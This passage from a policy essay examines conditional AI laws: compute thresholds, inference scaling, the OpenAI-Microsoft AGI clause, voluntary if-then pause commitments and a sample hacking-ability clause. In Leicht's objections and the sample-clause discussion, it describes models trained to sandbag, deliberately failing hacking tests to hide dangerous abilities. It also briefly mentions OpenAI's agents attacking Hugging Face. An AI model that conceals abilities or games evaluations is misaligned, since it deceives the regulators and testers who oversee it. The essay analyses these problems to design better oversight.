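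But a law on frontier models does not prevent a legislature from also regulating hiring or chatbots. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Frontier regulation does conflict with regulation of everyday uses when a frontier bill also overrides state laws on those uses, or when its supporters insist that narrow AI should stay free of new rules. Their position on narrow AI needs its own evidence, because the danger of superintelligence has no bearing on whether existing law protects a job applicant.

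## Laws passed now that take effect when a condition is met

Legislatures work slowly, so legislators who don't yet know whether an AI system will be dangerous can write rules now in a conditional law. Such a law imposes duties that begin only when a specific condition, called the trigger, is met. Legislatures already pass laws of this kind. A 1970 US law gives unemployed people extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state passes a set rate, so Congress doesn't have to create a new program from scratch in each recession.

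With a conditional AI law, companies would not pay for rules that turn out to be unnecessary, and legislators would not have to start drafting after the danger appeared. In the earlier example of the value of waiting, a rule costs 10 and there is a 10% chance of harm of 200. Acting now costs 10, while waiting costs 13 on average if 60% of the harm is locked in before the rule takes effect. A conditional law that cuts the locked-in share to 20% costs 5 on average.

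But triggers are sometimes wrong. If a trigger misses a harmful technology with probability f and goes off for a harmless one with probability a, the average loss is 5 + 8f + 9a. If both probabilities are 1/4, the average loss is 9.25, still slightly lower than the loss from acting now. If both are 1/3, it is 10.67, which is higher than the loss from acting now.

The result changes if the harm is 2,000. Even a trigger that never made a mistake would then lead to a loss of 41, compared with 10 for acting now, because a fifth of the harm would still occur. A conditional law against catastrophes therefore needs a trigger that goes off when almost none of the harm has happened.

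### The parts of a trigger

Whoever drafts such a law has to choose what to measure, what level triggers the law, who decides when it has been reached, what duty follows and how to revise these choices later. The European Union and California both measure the computation used in training, but they differ on nearly all the other choices.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model is among the riskiest if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission says it can also designate a model below that level, using criteria such as the model's number of users and its access to tools. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

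California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. Companies work out for themselves whether they are covered. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The vetoed *SB 1047* would have let a state agency update its definition by regulation.

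SB 53 also gives the department criteria for judging a definition. The definition should be simple, developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. These are good criteria for any trigger, though hardly any trigger meets all of them.

Both laws already apply to models on sale, so they are only partly conditional. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, was closer to fully conditional, because its general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was more than any model known at the time had used in training.

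### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | Can outsiders check it? | How a company could avoid it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Only with the company's records | Train a smaller model and add ability in other ways | Quickly, as training runs grow and methods improve |
| Company revenue | Easily, from audited accounts | Split the business, unless the law counts affiliates | Slowly |
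| Capability tests | Only with access to the model | Train for the test, or make the model do badly on purpose | Quickly, as models master the tasks |
| Incidents | Yes if they are public, rarely if they happen inside a company | Fail to report them | Slowly, but the harm has already begun |
| An official's finding | Yes, if the official publishes reasons | Lobby the official or withhold evidence | Slowly, if the official stays informed |
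| "AGI" | Not without an agreed definition | Dispute the definition | Whenever usage changes |

Revenue is the easiest condition to check and the least related to danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53 combines it with a computation threshold to spare smaller companies and less capable models. Revenue is a sensible test of who can afford the paperwork. But a laboratory funded by investors could train an enormous model while earning almost nothing, and SB 53's heavier duties would not apply to it. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this might require more legislation.

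Incidents are the most politically persuasive trigger. They suit harms that start small, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but are a very poor trigger for a pandemic. A legislature could use near misses instead, as aviation regulators do, but it would depend on companies to report events that nobody outside the company had noticed.

An official who decides whether a condition has been met can consider things that no formula covers, but the decision then depends on the official. Several US states passed abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. When it did, in June 2022, Missouri's attorney general took only minutes to issue the opinion that started his state's ban. He wanted the law to take effect and had no doubt that the condition had been met. An official who disliked an AI law, or feared for a local company's share price, could take much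 longer to decide whether a less clear condition had been met.

### Why computation after training matters

Computation became the standard trigger because developers can estimate it before training a model and because, for years, the models trained with the most computation were usually the most capable. Even then, the threshold needed frequent revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the leading companies soon covers many others.

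*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bengio also supported revising it. The power to revise a trigger is useful, but it gives companies and governments a reason to lobby.

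A more basic problem is inference scaling, in which a finished model does more computation each time it answers, for example by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra computation per answer.

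An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. By this rule, the model would perform like one trained with 10^25 if it used about 27 times as much computation per answer, and like one trained with 10^26 if it used about 720 times as much. The count of training operations under both laws would still be 10^24.

This trick has limits. With many methods, extra computation adds almost nothing after a certain point, and the gains are largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Running a model this way for millions of customers is also expensive, but someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software could afford to spend heavily on that one task.

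*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining the two kinds of computation into one measure by adding them on a logarithmic scale. Ord points out that any threshold that includes computation per answer depends on how people use the model, so the same model could be below the threshold one day and above it the next. The developer might not know this had happened, and the customer might not know the threshold existed. Ord considers a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that have learned to make good use of long reasoning. That would be more workable, though a regulator would have to decide which models qualify.

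Regulators could monitor AI use directly through the cloud companies that run the models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it is running. He found that commercial technology already supported fifteen of them, but rated none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on customers' privacy much more than counting the chips in a training run does.

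Ord was writing when reports suggested that larger training runs no longer brought worthwhile improvements. That evidently did not last, since Siegler quotes an OpenAI researcher describing GPT-6 Astra as the company's largest training run to date. Regulators can therefore still use training computation to identify many of the models worth examining. It works reasonably well for deciding whom to inspect, but poorly as the only condition for imposing an expensive duty.

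### The AGI clause

The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, have been the one long trial of AGI as a trigger. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only some "pre-AGI technologies," as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licenses did not cover such a system, according to wording quoted in Fortune (2024). By 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and OpenAI could in principle cut it off from the most valuable technology by declaring that AGI had arrived.

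OpenAI's public definition, based on economically valuable work, was too loose for a contract of this size. Willison cites reports that a confidential 2023 agreement added a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profits are measurable, but the test had little to do with general intelligence, since a highly capable model might fail it by selling badly and an advertising program might pass it by making enough money.

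Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was said to be worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The new terms, which OpenAI (2025) announced, also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

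The panel arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder confirms that the AGI clause is gone. When Brockman announced the AGI era that September, no payment or license depended on whether he was right. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and the payments would have ended if the panel agreed.

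Two rich companies with excellent lawyers tried a board's judgment, a profit figure and an expert panel before choosing dates. European legislators also insisted on fixed dates for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the trigger they rejected, under which the rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance existed, or on fixed final dates if it had not done so by then. Companies can plan around fixed dates, although those dates don't depend on what the technology can do.

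A statute could still succeed where the contract failed. Microsoft and OpenAI could keep their definition of AGI secret and rewrite their terms whenever both agreed. A law binds companies that never consented to it, so its trigger has to be public and clear enough for a court to apply, and changing it may take years. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early under the contract, but it would gain from never declaring it under a law that imposed inspections.

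This history suggests that legislators should not let a company with a stake in the outcome decide whether the condition has been met, and should not use "AGI" as the condition. They can instead name the ability they are worried about, such as breaking into well-defended computers. They should also set a fallback date for at least some duties, as the 2025 agreement and the Commission's proposal both did, in case whoever is responsible never decides.

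### Leicht's objections

Leicht argues against early comprehensive rules because technology moves faster than the people drafting them. He considered conditional laws as a way around this problem. He thinks the idea "looks elegant on a whiteboard" but would work badly in practice, for two reasons.

His first objection is about measurement. A vague condition, such as the judgment of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure whether the law applies to them, while a specific one, such as a score on a set of tests, encourages manipulation. Developers might train their models to do well on the tests or, worse, to hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

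The law can partly answer this objection by using both kinds of condition, with a precise test for ordinary cases and an official who can act when the test is clearly wrong. The EU does roughly this by combining a numerical threshold with a power to designate models. Companies would still face some uncertainty, as they do in most areas of safety law. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra over its hacking ability also suggests that tests can already support some decisions. However, OpenAI ran those tests on its own model and chose how to respond, so the case is weak evidence of how well tests work when a company badly wants its model to fail them.

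Leicht's second objection is that politicians want to show voters they have dealt with a problem, and they get little credit for a law that may not take effect for years, if ever. The abortion laws are a counterexample, since legislators passed them for voters who cared intensely about the issue and understood what would start the bans. An AI law that depended on a score in a hacking test would be much harder to explain. Its sponsors could make it more attractive by adding a requirement that starts immediately, such as incident reporting.

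A dormant law also gives its opponents time to get rid of it, as happened in Colorado.

### Promises without legal force

The best-known case for conditional rules is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky proposed commitments under which, if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users could not get that help.

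Karnofsky thought this could unite people who disagreed about the danger. People who doubt that AI will ever help build such a weapon lose little by agreeing to safeguards in case it does, and people who expect it to happen soon get safeguards prepared in advance. He saw companies' voluntary commitments partly as practice for later regulation. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, and he later joined the company.

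Anthropic had adopted commitments like these in 2023, promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025 these commitments led the company to apply stricter security and safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a biological or similar weapon. A cautious trigger should work this way, without requiring proof that the model is dangerous.

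In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Adding safeguards had been somewhat expensive and inconvenient, but a pause could have made the company lose its place among the leading developers. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of rival firms, a company that stops alone falls behind. A promise to pause alone is therefore very hard to keep as the condition for pausing gets closer, even if it was easy to make when the condition seemed distant.

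This example from one company is a reason to prefer conditional laws to promises, because a law can require every competitor in its jurisdiction to stop at the same point, and repealing it takes a public vote. It doesn't show that conditional laws fail. But legislators have to write the conditions themselves. SB 53 lets large developers change the safety frameworks they have to follow, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company could lawfully remove a promise to pause shortly before it applied.

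### A sample clause

A short conditional law on hacking ability might read as follows. The institute in it is an imaginary public testing body.

1. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^24 operations must let the institute test it before using it widely, inside the company or outside.
2. If the model completes half of the institute's secret hacking tasks, or the institute's director finds in writing that it has equivalent abilities, the developer must protect it against theft and may not release it until a licensed auditor approves its safeguards.
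3. The duties in clause 2 end after 180 days unless the director renews them.
4. The institute must replace the tasks every year and may raise or lower the number in clause 1.

The training limit could miss a dangerous model. A company could train a model with 8 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit, and turn it into an excellent hacker by letting it reason for hours. The company wouldn't have to submit it for testing. The director could still make a finding, but only if somebody told her about the model, so the law also needs to protect employees who report dangers, and perhaps require companies to disclose surprising abilities in models of any size. Clause 1 does at least apply before release, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had them. The EU's law may also cover some unreleased models, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It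 to Be Bound by It*.

The test could also raise a false alarm. Another model completes 55% of the tasks, in which nobody defends the computers, but cannot break into a company with a competent security team. Its developer pays for an audit and may have to delay the release by up to 180 days. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can do would more than double in that time. A rival whose model completed 49% can release it immediately. Clause 3 limits the damage, and the law could limit it further if the test score triggered only the security duty and blocking a release required a finding by the director.

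A third company games the test by training its model to do badly whenever a task looks like hacking. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't help, because the model has learned to fail at hacking tasks in general. The institute would need the right to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and the right to compare its results with the company's internal ones. The clause should also say "can complete" instead of "completes," and the law should punish deliberate concealment. If the company has really removed the ability, it has achieved the law's purpose, and the only remaining worry is that someone could restore it.

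Most of these repairs give the institute more access and the director more discretion. They make the law harder to evade but less predictable, so Leicht's first objection is still partly right. The clause also needs a well-staffed institute from its first day, long before any model triggers the expensive duties. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests what would happen without enough staff.

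### Sunset clauses and reporting duties

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Unlike a trigger, it imposes duties now and requires somebody to defend them later. This suits a harm that people can already see but may soon understand better, such as chatbots' effects on teenagers. It suits AGI less well, because companies would pay to comply during years when the rules might not be needed, and the law could expire just before they became necessary.

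If Congress did nothing, a conditional law's duties would still begin once the trigger was met, but a law with a sunset clause would expire. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after it passed. A sunset date does not guarantee a careful review, since Congress kept extending the PATRIOT Act's records provision for years. A legislature can combine the two approaches by starting the sunset period only when the duties begin, as clause 3 of the sample does.

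Lawmakers can require reporting without forecasting which technical approach will succeed, and a false alarm leads only to some paperwork. Most triggers also depend on reporting, because an official can't make a finding without information. In California, an official could use the summaries of risks from internal use that SB 53 normally requires every three months. The main reason to attach conditional duties to reports is that reports don't stop a dangerous release.

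California's first recommendations on whether to change SB 53's definitions and its first public summary of reported incidents are due by January 1, 2027. If the department recommends a different threshold, the legislature will still have to pass a bill to adopt it.
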